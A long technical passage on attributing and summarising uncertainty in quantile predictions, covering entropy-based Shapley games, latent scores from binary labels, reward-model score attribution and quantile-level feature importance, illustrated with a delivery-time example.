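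Interval width and entropy can respond very differently when a distribution changes shape. In the example of the incomplete address, the 80% interval widens almost sevenfold, from 8.6 to 59.6 minutes. The entropy rises by only 0.15, as much as if the standard deviation of a normal distribution had grown by 16%. Entropy depends on how the probability is divided between normal and failed deliveries, but hardly on how far apart the two groups are. If a failed delivery took 900 minutes instead of 90, the entropy would be the same. The width or the upper quantile is therefore the better quantity to explain when each minute of delay costs money. However, the width can jump when a small change in probability moves one end of the interval across a gap in the distribution.

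They can also disagree about several outcomes at once. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, consider forecasts of several quantities, such as demand in successive hours. They define three levels of games:

- The marginal game explains the entropy of each quantity separately.
- The sequential game explains the entropy of each quantity when the earlier ones are known.
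- The joint game explains the entropy of all quantities together.

A feature's joint attribution is the sum of its sequential attributions. The sum of its marginal attributions minus its joint attribution measures how much the feature strengthens the dependence between the quantities.

In an artificial example with four outputs, one feature affected only the mean and another affected only the correlation between outputs. The mean feature had zero attribution in all three games. The correlation feature had zero attribution in the marginal game, but in the sequential game it had the largest negative attribution for a case with a correlation of about 0.92. An analyst who explains a separate interval for each hour would miss the correlation feature.

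Whether a feature raises or lowers uncertainty can depend on the decision. If a driver makes two deliveries whose times each have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.92 lowers their joint entropy by 0.94 nats, because the first delivery time now largely predicts the second. But it also widens the 80% interval for the total time from 29 to 40 minutes, because the deliveries now tend to run early or late together. A feature that raises the correlation therefore reduces uncertainty in the entropy game, even though it makes the total time less certain for the dispatcher who plans the driver's shift.

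Koenen and colleagues also compared two forecasting models, DeepAR and Chronos, on electricity data. The models' average errors were nearly equal (0.127 and 0.13), but dependence between time steps made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos. The size of the difference is uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropy from Chronos's sampled forecasts gave substantially different results. Calculating entropy requires the whole distribution, or the joint distribution if there are several outcomes, whereas calculating the width of an interval requires only two quantiles. An analyst can therefore explain the width using a network with heads at 0.1 and 0.9, but to explain the entropy they would have to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution.

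## Explaining a latent score learned from yes/no labels or comparisons

A network can also estimate quantiles of a quantity that nobody recorded. Suppose the delivery company had recorded only whether each order took longer than 50 minutes. A network trained on these labels can output a score for how late an order tends to be, and even several quantiles of that score. Attribution software runs on these outputs as usual, but the labels provide much less information about the score than recorded times would.

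### The threshold model

Let Z be the hidden score, here the delivery time minus 50 minutes. The label is

Y = 1 if Z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Economists use this model for choices. In an example from *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026), Z is the difference between a voter's preferences for two candidates. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1975 how to estimate the median of Z up to scale without assuming a particular noise distribution, and in 1985 he extended the method to other quantile levels. His maximum score estimator looks for a function f(x) that makes the following sum as large as possible:

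sum of Y − (1 − τ) over all cases with f(x) ≥ 0

If two of ten orders with identical inputs are late, then at τ = 0.9 each late order adds 0.9 to the sum and each on-time order subtracts 0.1. Including all ten raises the sum by 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so f should be positive for them. At τ = 0.5, including them changes the sum by 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0, so f should be negative. In general, the best f is positive where P(Y = 1 | x) is above 1 − τ, which is also where the true τ-quantile of Z is positive.

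The labels can therefore be used to learn the sign of a latent quantile, but not its size. Volgushev (2013) points out in *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* that multiplying Z by any positive number leaves every label unchanged. He fixes the scale by dividing all coefficients by the absolute value of one of them, and warns against reading the results as ordinary quantile regression coefficients.

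The error of Manski's estimator also shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of the usual four. In *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which a smooth objective restores the usual rate, though they call these conditions nontrivial.

### The deep version

A sign has no useful gradient, so Tambwekar and colleagues train their network on a likelihood instead. For each level τ they assume Z = f_τ(x) + ε, where f_τ is one head of the network and the noise ε follows an asymmetric Laplace distribution. Its density is

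τ(1 − τ) · exp(−τε) if ε ≥ 0, and τ(1 − τ) · exp((1 − τ)ε) if ε < 0

The exponent is the pinball loss of ε with a minus sign, so if Z were observed, maximising this likelihood would be the same as minimising the pinball loss. The noise is negative with probability τ, which makes f_τ(x) the τ-quantile of Z. Integrating the density over all ε that bring Z to zero or above gives the class probability:

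P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 − τ · exp(−(1 − τ) · f_τ(x)) if f_τ(x) > 0, and (1 − τ) · exp(τ · f_τ(x)) if f_τ(x) ≤ 0

For example, a score of 5.88 on the 0.9 head gives 1 − 0.9 · exp(−0.588) = 0.5. The loss for one case is the negative logarithm of the probability the head assigns to the actual label. Tambwekar and colleagues sum this loss over the heads and add the crossing penalty described earlier.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is smallest when each head reproduces the true class probability p(x). Solving the formula for the score shows what an ideal head outputs:

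f_τ = log(τ/(1 − p)) / (1 − τ) if p > 1 − τ, and log(p/(1 − τ)) / τ if p ≤ 1 − τ

| Class probability p | 0.1 head | 0.5 head | 0.9 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −21.97 | −3.22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5.88 | 0 | 5.88 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.22 | 21.97 |

The scores rise from left to right in every row, so the crossing penalty is zero for the ideal heads and does not shift them from this solution. Tambwekar and colleagues do not discuss the formula's implications for attributions, but several follow directly.

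### What a score of zero means

A score of zero on the τ-head corresponds to a class probability of 1 − τ, which is one half on the 0.5 head, as for an ordinary logit. An order that is equally likely to be late or punctual scores −5.88 on the 0.1 head and +5.88 on the 0.9 head. Someone who reads the sign as the predicted class would therefore call the same order punctual on the 0.1 head and late on the 0.9 head.

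This affects the choice of reference, because the usual advice for classifiers is to pick a reference input with a score near zero. On the 0.9 head, an order with that score has a 10% chance of being late. If the explained order scores 5.88, its attributions account for the rise from 10% to 50%. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that the order will probably be late.

### Sizes and shares

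The asymmetric Laplace distribution also has a scale parameter, which Tambwekar and colleagues set to 1. Setting it to 2 would double every score and attribution without changing the class probabilities. A SHAP value of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, but the statement that traffic accounts for 30% of a difference remains true at any scale.

A change of unit leaves the shares unchanged, but a different noise distribution changes the scale nonlinearly. This changes how Shapley values divide an output, as it did for minutes and log-minutes. Suppose the reference order is late with probability 0.2. Heavy traffic alone would raise this to 0.5, a long distance alone to 0.8, and both together to 0.9. The next table shows the scores for these four probabilities and the resulting Shapley values.

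| Explained output | Traffic | Distance | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 head | 5.17 | 9.87 | 34% |
| 0.5 head | 1.61 | 3.44 | 32% |
| 0.9 head | 5.82 | 14.98 | 28% |
| Log-odds (logistic noise) | 1.10 | 2.49 | 31% |

All four rows describe the same probabilities. Traffic's share falls from 34% to 28% entirely because of the curves that turn probabilities into scores, so the decline is not evidence that traffic matters less for the worst delays.

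### One probability behind every head

If every head fits perfectly, each score is an increasing function of the same p(x). As with minutes and log-minutes, the score's gradient is then the gradient of p(x) times a positive factor:

∇f_τ(x) = h_τ′(p(x)) · ∇p(x)

where h_τ is the curve that turns a probability into the score of the τ-head. At p = 0.5 the factor h_τ′ is 20 for the 0.1 and 0.9 heads and 4 for the 0.5 head. Saliency maps for different levels therefore differ only in overall strength. They cannot show a feature that shifts the centre of the latent distribution separately from one that widens it, which is what analysts usually hope to learn from several quantiles.

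In the delivery example, a long trip averages 52 minutes in both light and heavy traffic, but the standard deviation is 2 minutes in light traffic and 8 in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic lowers the probability of taking longer than 50 minutes from 0.841 to 0.599, because the wider spread puts more trips below 50 minutes.

| Quantile level | True effect of heavy traffic on delivery time (minutes) | Effect on the ideal head (no unit) |
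|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7.69 | −3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.86 |
| 0.9 | +7.69 | −9.28 |

In the 0.9 head, heavy traffic appears to shorten deliveries, although it raises the true 0.9-quantile by almost eight minutes. The head fits its labels perfectly, but infinitely many latent distributions give the same class probabilities, and the assumed noise determines which one the head learns.

The direction of the gradient is still right for one latent quantile, the one that equals zero at x. Its level is τ = 1 − p(x). At Z = 0, the gradient formula for conditional quantiles gives ∇Q_τ(x) = ∇p(x)/f(0 | x), where f(0 | x) is the density of Z at zero. For the long trip in light traffic, τ is 0.16. Heavy traffic lowers this quantile of delivery time from 50 to 44 minutes, so the negative sign is correct at that level.

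To recover scale effects from labels, an analyst has to compare cases rather than heads. If the company delivers over a continuous range of distances, the analyst can find where the probability of taking longer than 50 minutes reaches 0.1 and 0.9. It reaches 0.1 at 6.86 kilometres in light traffic and 4.94 in heavy traffic, and 0.9 at 8.14 kilometres in light traffic and 10.06 in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic thus raises the 0.9-quantile by as much as 1.92 extra kilometres would, and lowers the 0.1-quantile by the same amount.

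Volgushev's linear model makes this comparison automatically. He assumes that each latent quantile is a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each level, so the cases whose latent quantile is near zero at a given level determine that level's weights for all cases. He proves that in large samples the estimates at different levels depend on disjoint sets of cases. A deep network doesn't make the linear assumption, so this reason to expect its heads to respond differently to the same feature no longer applies.

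### The coverage tests

Tambwekar and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. They took nine regression datasets, including house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, and turned each into two classification problems by splitting the outcome at two thresholds. They trained the network using only the resulting labels, then counted how often the true outcome was below each head's prediction.

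| Quantile level | Average coverage over 18 problems | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

On average this is close to perfect, which shows that the distances between the heads are often about right for the dataset as a whole. But a raw score cannot be compared with a price, so they first rescaled the true outcomes to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and shifted and scaled all heads so that the median head had the same mean and standard deviation. This rescaling uses information about the hidden outcome that the labels do not contain. It also makes coverage near 0.5 likely for the median head, since two quantities with the same mean differ by zero on average.

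More importantly for attribution, coverage is an average over all cases, so a network whose upper head was its median head plus a constant could pass the test with no information about which inputs widen the distribution. The simulated tests can't show whether a network has learned this information either, because in all six the outcome is a function of one input plus noise with the same distribution everywhere, so there is no scale effect to find. Without scale effects, all true quantiles move in the same direction as p(x), and saliency maps that agree across quantile levels are correct.

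Real heads will not fit perfectly, and their saliency maps will differ somewhat. The derivation is a reason for caution about these differences, because limited data, the network's architecture or early stopping can each cause them even without any information about the spread of Z.

### SHAP values for the mean latent score

For explanation, Tambwekar and colleagues combine the heads into one number. They spread each head's output over the neighbouring quantile levels with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1, which yields a smooth quantile curve, and then average this curve over all levels between 0 and 1. The result estimates the mean of the latent score. Both steps are linear, so the mean is a weighted sum of the heads,

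mean(x) = w_1 · f_τ1(x) + … + w_m · f_τm(x)

with weights that depend only on the levels and the kernel. Since Shapley values are linear too,

φ_i(mean) = w_1 · φ_i(f_τ1) + … + w_m · φ_i(f_τm)

An analyst who has every head's SHAP values for the same reference cases can compute the mean's SHAP values with a few multiplications. With equal weights on the three heads in the table of shares, traffic receives 4.20 and distance 9.43. The median head contributes an eighth of the 4.20, because the outer heads have much larger scores.

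Two networks trained on the same labels can therefore give very different means if they have different sets of levels. For a case with p = 0.9 and heads from 0.1 to 0.9, the 0.9 head would supply about a third of the mean with the published weights. A head at 0.99 would output 229. As the outermost levels approach 0 and 1, the ideal mean for such a case grows without limit. Under a perfect fit, the mean increases with p(x), as each head's output does.

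Tambwekar and colleagues applied the method to a heart-disease dataset and made a summary plot of the SHAP values of the mean latent score for the test patients. They did not compare this plot with SHAP values for an ordinary classifier. Such a plot can show which measurements influenced the score most and in which direction, but the SHAP values on its axis have no medical unit.

They also took a patient with average measurements, varied the maximum heart rate in steps of one beat and plotted the predicted quantiles as a band, which they call the region of uncertainty. A band that contains zero indicates an uncertain diagnosis, whatever its width. An ideal band between the 0.1 and 0.9 heads is 11.8 wide at p = 0.5, 22.0 at p = 0.9 and 42.4 at p = 0.99, so it is narrowest where the diagnosis is least certain. If an analyst subtracted the attributions of the two heads, as one does to explain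 a prediction interval in minutes, a symptom that settles the diagnosis would appear to add uncertainty.

### Counting levels instead of reading scores

The labels determine only the signs of the latent quantiles, so it makes sense to use only the signs. Volgushev recovers the class probability p as the share of levels at which the latent quantile is positive. For example, if the quantile is negative at every level below 0.3 and positive above, then Z is negative with probability 0.3 and p is 0.7. Multiplying the score at each level by a positive number doesn't change this share.

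Challa, Dhavala and Saha (2024), in *QuantProb*, apply this idea to classifiers that someone has already trained. Retraining with a quantile loss would change the classifier, so they use a symmetry of the pinball loss. For a label y of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability q,

L_τ(y, q) = L_(1 − q)(y, 1 − τ)

With y = 1, both sides equal τ(1 − q). The quantile level and the probability can thus swap roles, and a cutoff on the probability can stand in for a quantile level. The procedure has three steps:

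1. For each level τ, relabel every training case as 1 if the existing classifier gives it a probability above 1 − τ.
2. Train a second network, with τ as an additional input, to predict the new labels.
3. For a new case, report the share of levels at which the second network's score is positive.

A case with an original probability of 0.73 gets the new label 1 at every level above 0.27. With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, that is seven of the nine, a fraction of 0.78. In practice, Challa and colleagues set the cutoffs by ranking the original scores, which avoids rounding problems for probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

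They tested the method on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. As the corruption grew more severe, this error rose for the classifier's own probabilities but stayed roughly constant, though above zero, for the method's probabilities. When they used a standard correction to remove the method's error on clean images, the error rose with severity.

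Attributions of the counted probability are in percentage points, so 12 points for traffic means the same for every network and every set of levels, apart from rounding when there are few levels. Plain gradients do not work on this probability, for the same reason they fail on unsmoothed ranks, but SHAP works because it needs only outputs. *QuantProb* also makes the dependence between levels explicit, because it derives the training labels for every level from one number, the original classifier's output. Differences in attribution between levels therefore describe how the second network generalises and cannot reveal a separate effect on the spread of Z.

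### Scores learned from comparisons

Reward models learn a latent score from comparisons instead of yes/no labels. Developers of language models show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network r(x, y) to score response y to prompt x. They then use the score to train the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, give the usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

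P(A preferred) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, A)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), which is the log-odds of preferring A to B. Unlike the threshold model, this formula fixes the unit of the score, but it does not fix the zero point. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities. The added amount can also differ between prompts, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the same data equally well for any function c.

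When attributions cover the prompt as well as the response, the term c(x) adds its own Shapley values, by linearity, to those of the prompt's words and nothing to those of the response. The comparisons don't constrain c, so a large attribution for a word in the prompt may reflect an arbitrary choice made during training. The safest quantity to explain is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, because c(x) cancels and the result is in log-odds.

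The unit of a latent score depends on how developers built the model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two published reward models on the same kinds of response pairs. The average score gap between the two responses was 4.5 to 9.4 in Skywork, which has a single score, and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives. Both models chose the better response in about 94% of a set of diagnostic pairs. An attribution of 0.05 would be negligible in Skywork but could decide the comparison in ArmoRM.

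### Shapley values for the words of a response

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values of a reward model's score to improve language model training. A language model normally receives one score for a whole response, which doesn't show how much each part contributed. SCAR divides the score among the parts and gives the model each part's share at the end of that part.

The players in the Shapley game are tokens (words or pieces of words), phrases or sentences, depending on the length of the response. To compute v(S), the method keeps the parts in S in their places, fills the rest with blank spaces and runs the reward model. Exact Shapley values would require 2^N runs for N parts, so Cao and colleagues use Owen values, a variant that arranges the parts in nested groups and, when valuing one part, adds or removes the groups that don't contain it only as wholes. The number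 of runs then grows with the square of N. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours of computing with tokens as players and 7 hours with phrases.

One example is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The method gave "moving" +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, and it gave the criticism negative values. An earlier method, which divides the score among tokens according to the model's attention weights, cannot produce negative shares, and it gave most of the credit to the final full stop. In this task the score came from a sentiment classifier. The other two tasks used reward models trained on human preferences.

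| Task | Score with one reward at the end | Score with equal shares per token | Score with SCAR | How often a judge preferred SCAR to one reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 | – |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 | 61.2% |
| Answers to instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 | 56.3% |

The judges were other language models. Their verdicts are easier to interpret than the scores, which come from different reward models. If the gain of 2.75 on summaries were a difference in log-odds between two typical summaries, people should prefer the SCAR version about 94% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 61% of the time. Training a language model to raise a particular score tends to raise the score more than it improves the text.

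The results show that the Shapley shares are useful for training, but not that they correctly identify what the reward model responded to. Equal shares, which contain no information about individual words, also beat the single reward in two of the three tasks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score incomplete text sensibly. The comparisons offer little support for that assumption because people judged whole responses. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that comparisons between clips of movement constrain how whole clips rank but do not determine a unique reward for each step.

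#### The missing zero point

The shares also depend on the zero point of the preference score, which is arbitrary. Cao and colleagues set v(∅), the value of an empty response, to 0 so that the shares add up to the full score. If a developer adds a constant c to the reward model's output, every other v(S) rises by c while v(∅) stays at 0. The extra c goes to whichever part is added first. Each of the N parts comes first with probability 1/N, so each share rises by c/N.

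Suppose a response has five sentences and one of them lowers the score, with a share of −0.5. Adding 10 to all scores raises every share by 2, so that sentence's share becomes +1.5 even though no human comparison has changed. Using the reward model's actual score for a blank response as v(∅) fixes this, because the constant then cancels in every difference. The shares then add up to the response's score minus the blank response's score, as in ordinary SHAP.

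*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a token's attribution as the score of the full text minus the score after a meaningless padding token replaces that token. Any constant added to the score cancels in the subtraction. To save computation, the method estimates the difference from the gradient. It shares a weakness with other methods that remove one feature at a time, because if two sentences make the same point, removing either one may hardly change the score.

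Rescaling attributions can make them depend on the score's arbitrary unit again. Koo and colleagues compute SHAP values for each token of a response and turn them into positive shares with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Two tokens with SHAP values of 1 and 2 get shares of 27% and 73%. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the values would be 10 and 20, and the second token would get more than 99.99%. Softmax also turns negative attributions into small positive shares. Their experiments measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Compared with training on a single reward, training with these shares and no further tuning raised that rate from 48.7% to 54.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on the other.

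A score can also be attributed to parts of the reward model instead of words. The score is a weighted sum of contributions from the model's layers, so Nadaf could divide it exactly among 64 components. He then swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse response and measured how much the score changed. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. He tested only one response pair in each of three categories, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that contributions can add up exactly to the score and still be a poor guide to what would change it.

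## Summarising attributions over a population at a given quantile

Most of the attributions so far explain a single order. A dispatcher planning next year's routes wants to know which features matter across all orders at the 0.9 quantile, and this question can have any of three meanings.

| Question | Summary that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which features move the network's 0.9-quantile outputs? | Average size of the 0.9 head's SHAP values |
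| Which features account for the orders with the highest predictions? | Average attribution among orders at a chosen level of the predictions |
| Which features does a model need to predict the 0.9-quantile well? | Rise in the pinball loss when a feature is missing |

The label "feature importance" fits all three, but a feature can rank first on one and last on another.

### The average size of SHAP values

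The usual summary is the average of one head's absolute SHAP values over the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, report that scientists increasingly use this average to rank features and discard the lowest-ranked. In the delivery example, the average at τ = 0.9 is 12.00 minutes for distance and 3.84 minutes for traffic. At the median, the average for traffic is zero, so each head needs its own ranking.

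These figures come from ordinary SHAP. The quantile-given-subset value function gives nearly the same averages, 12.00 and 3.19, but very different attributions for individual orders.

The average also depends on how common a feature value is. Suppose 2% of orders have an incomplete address, which adds 50 minutes to the 0.9-quantile regardless of distance and traffic. The address gets an attribution of +49 minutes for each of these orders and −1 minute for every other order, so the average size is 0.02 × 49 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.96 minutes. The address ranks below traffic, although no other feature delays an order by as much.

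A network may use a feature even when the feature's average attribution is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features for data points that lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This can happen because marginal removal also evaluates the function at feature combinations outside the ring, where its values can be chosen to cancel the effect.

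To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently, then average the SHAP values over the shuffled data. They prove that a small average then justifies discarding the feature. However, the shuffled data contain impossible orders, so a feature can also have a large average because of how the network behaves on inputs that never occur.

### Attributions at a chosen level of the predictions

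To explain what the slowest orders have in common, an analyst can average attributions over those orders alone. Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, do this for every level of the predictions. For a model μ and a level α, they define the attribution of feature j as

S_j(α) = E[ X_j · ∂μ(X)/∂x_j | μ(X) = the α-quantile of μ(X) ]

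The term being averaged is gradient times input. The condition restricts the average to cases whose prediction equals the α-quantile of all predictions.

The quantile in this method's name is taken over the predictions for different cases, and the model μ predicts a mean. The level α therefore gives a position in the ranking of cases by prediction, while τ is a quantile level for the possible outcomes of a single case. An analyst can use both by applying the method to a quantile head. The next table shows the result for the 0.9 head of the delivery example, with the average order (5 kilometres, traffic 0.5) as the reference.

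| Level α | Orders at that level | Predicted 0.9-quantile | Distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Short, light | 30.56 | −12.00 | −3.84 |
| 0.4 | Short, heavy | 38.25 | −12.00 | +3.84 |
| 0.6 | Long, light | 54.56 | +12.00 | −3.84 |
| 0.9 | Long, heavy | 62.25 | +12.00 | +3.84 |

If μ predicted the mean delivery time instead, traffic would receive an attribution of zero at every α, including 0.9, because it has no effect on the mean. An analyst who read that result as an explanation of the 90th percentile of delivery time would miss the 7.69 minutes heavy traffic adds to that percentile.

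The method does pick up rare features with large effects. If 2% of orders have the incomplete address described above, those orders occupy every level above 0.98. At those levels, the attribution to the address is 49 minutes, compared with at most 12 for distance.

#### The link to Value-at-Risk

The formula comes from risk management. If the reference is zero and every order's distance grows by a fraction ε, the α-quantile of the predictions changes at the rate S_j(α) per unit of ε. For the long trips in heavy traffic, S_j is 8 × 4 = 32 minutes, so making every distance 1% longer would raise the 0.9-quantile of the predictions by 0.32 minutes. When μ(X) is the expected loss on a randomly chosen contract, the α-quantile is the Value-at-Risk of the expected losses, and S_j measures its sensitivity to feature j.

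Merz and colleagues also describe a more general version that weights cases by the rank of their predictions. Equal weights give the average attribution over the whole population. Putting weight only on the top tenth gives an attribution for the average of those predictions, which should be less noisy than one at a single quantile level because it uses more cases.

#### The reference point

Gradient times input compares each case with zero, and the attributions add up only approximately:

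α-quantile of μ(X) ≈ μ(0) + S_1(α) + … + S_d(α)

The approximation is exact for a linear model. For μ = x_1 · x_2 at the input (2, 3), the output is 6, but each feature receives 6, for a total of 12. Merz and colleagues correct this with second derivatives. Here the correction subtracts the interaction of 6, which leaves each feature with 3 if they share it equally.

They also replace zero with a better reference point, found by searching for the one that brings the corrected attributions closest to the actual quantiles of the predictions over a grid of levels. The search can stop at a local optimum, and one reference may suit some levels badly. Separate references for, say, the levels from 0.95 to 0.99 would fit those levels better, but attributions at different levels would no longer be comparable.

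The correction needs a smooth network. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction vanishes even when features interact. For most quantile networks, averaging SHAP values or integrated gradients over the cases near the chosen level is therefore simpler. Merz and colleagues mention Shapley values as an alternative, and these add up for every case because they satisfy completeness.

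#### The bicycle data

Their worked example uses 17,379 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, from 2011 and 2012. A network with three hidden layers predicts the expected share of rentals by casual rather than registered users. This share averages 17%, and they explain its log-odds. They smooth the attributions over hours whose predictions have neighbouring ranks, because few hours have exactly the same prediction.

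Shuffling one feature at a time identified the hour, working day and temperature as the most important features. Attributions at each quantile level added the month and showed at which levels each feature matters. At α = 0.2, temperature, month and working day explained most of the difference from the reference, while at α = 0.6 the hour was important. These results leave out interactions, which were strongest at low levels. Dividing the interactions among the features changed the importance of the hour at α = 0.2, so the ranking at that level depends on how the analyst treats interactions.

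For an hour at α = 0.9, the network predicts a larger expected share of casual users than for 90% of hours. The actual share in that hour was not necessarily unusually large for the conditions. Merz and colleagues would have needed a quantile network to study unusually large shares of that kind.

### The rise in pinball loss

A feature can move the predictions a great deal and still be unnecessary, if other features carry the same information. Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, therefore measure importance by accuracy:

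importance of a feature = expected pinball loss of the best model without it − expected pinball loss of the best model with all features

The same definition works for a group of features. The importance is never negative, and leaving out more features never lowers it. For the delivery example, the expected losses are:

| Features known | Loss at τ = 0.9 | Loss at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 6.12 |
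| Distance | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| Traffic | 1.90 | 6.12 |
| Both | 0.88 | 1.99 |

At τ = 0.9, leaving out distance raises the loss by 1.90 − 0.88 = 1.02, and leaving out traffic raises it by 0.24. At the median, traffic has no importance, which agrees with its SHAP values.

#### Quantile-oriented Shapley effects

Leaving out one feature at a time doesn't measure what a feature adds when others are missing too. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* uses Shapley effects, which average a feature's contribution over every combination of other features that may be missing. The value function is the pinball loss that remains when a set of features is unknown. At τ = 0.9, distance receives ½ · (1.99 − 1.12) + ½ · (1.90 − 0.88) = 0.95 and traffic receives 0.17. These add up to 1.12, the total loss reduction from the two features.

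These effects can change with the quantile level even in a simple model. One example in the paper is Y = X_1 − X_2, where both inputs are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. Each input is usually small but occasionally large, so high values of Y come mostly from a large X_1 and low values from a large X_2. At τ = 0.9, X_1 accounts for 76% of the total and X_2 for 24%, and at τ = 0.1 the shares are reversed. Variance-based importance would give each input 50%. If the output is a sum of normally distributed inputs, the shares are the same at every level.

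The paper also covers two simpler indices. The first-order index is the fraction by which the loss falls when only one feature is known. The total index is the fraction of the loss that remains when only that feature is unknown. In the paper's examples, the Shapley effects lie between the two. The Shapley effects always add up to 100%, but the simpler indices may not.

The theory assumes that the inputs determine the outcome exactly, as in a computer simulation. Delivery times vary even when all features are known, so 0.88 of the original loss of 1.99 remains. The total index of a useless feature, such as the order number, would therefore be 0.88/1.99 = 44% instead of zero. The Shapley effects avoid this problem because the remaining 0.88 cancels in every difference.

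*On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* gives no algorithm for estimating the Shapley effects from data. *Random Forest based Qantile Oriented Sensitivity Analysis indices estimation* (Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps, 2021) introduces random forest estimators for the first-order index. On a test model with two inputs and 10,000 cases, the two recommended estimators had a typical error of at most 0.018, even at τ = 0.99, where older methods had errors of up to 0.11.

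#### Reusing the network instead of refitting

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes SAGE as an additive summary of a model's predictive power. SAGE averages over the missing features instead of refitting the model (*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, 2025).

For a quantile head, this brings back the problem with averages of quantiles. If the dispatcher knows nothing, the average prediction of 46.41 minutes has a loss of 3.73, almost twice the 1.99 of the correct marginal quantile. If the dispatcher knows only the traffic, the loss rises to 4.04. The Shapley values of these losses are 2.88 for distance and −0.03 for traffic, so traffic appears to make the predictions slightly worse, although it improves them. Using predictions from the quantile-given-subset value function, for instance from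 a network trained with masked inputs, gives the correct values of 0.95 for distance and 0.17 for traffic.

Shuffling, which Laporta and colleagues used on their insurance data, takes even less computation. In the delivery example, shuffling distance raises the loss by 4.30 and shuffling traffic raises it by 0.40. Both increases are larger than those from refitting because the network receives false values and is not retrained.

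### One feature that duplicates another

The three questions have clearly different answers when features overlap. Suppose the company also records each customer's postcode, which determines the distance exactly, but the network uses the distance and ignores the postcode.

| Summary at τ = 0.9 | Distance | Postcode | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of SHAP values, marginal removal (minutes) | 12.00 | 0 | 3.84 |
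| Attribution at α = 0.9 of the predictions (minutes) | +12.00 | 0 | +3.84 |
| Rise in loss after shuffling | 4.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rise in loss after dropping and refitting | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Quantile-oriented Shapley effect | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Distance ranks first in the top three rows, but a new model could use the postcode instead. Traffic is the only feature that the others cannot replace. The Shapley effects divide the credit between distance and postcode, although the network never uses the postcode.

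To choose which features to keep, an analyst has to compare the losses of whole sets of features, because none of the rows gives the answer directly. Only one of distance and postcode is needed, but dropping every feature with zero importance after refitting would remove both, and relying on the Shapley effects would keep both. Sarpong and Commey warn that a global Shapley score is not automatically a criterion for selecting features.

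Shuffling also pairs distances with postcodes that contradict them, so the model has to extrapolate. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) attributes the shift towards conditional methods to this problem. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines a conditional method for any loss function, including the pinball loss. It redraws a feature's values while preserving their dependence on the other features. Since the postcode fixes the distance, redrawing would leave distance unchanged, and its importance would be zero without any refitting.

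### Uncertainty about the importance

The estimated rise in loss from removing a feature includes the errors of both the model with all features and the model without that feature. If a prediction misses the true quantile by v minutes, the expected pinball loss rises by about ½ · f · v², where f is the density of the outcome at the quantile. The two models' errors generally differ in size, so subtracting one loss from the other does not cancel them.

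Nakamura and Shiraishi work out the consequences for quantile regression forests, in which each tree learns from a random subsample of the data. They fit both forests on one half of the data and compare their losses on the other half. If the subsamples grow more slowly than the square root of the number of cases, the forests' errors become negligible and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. If the subsamples grow faster, the remaining bias is larger than the random variation, and the intervals may almost never contain the true importance.

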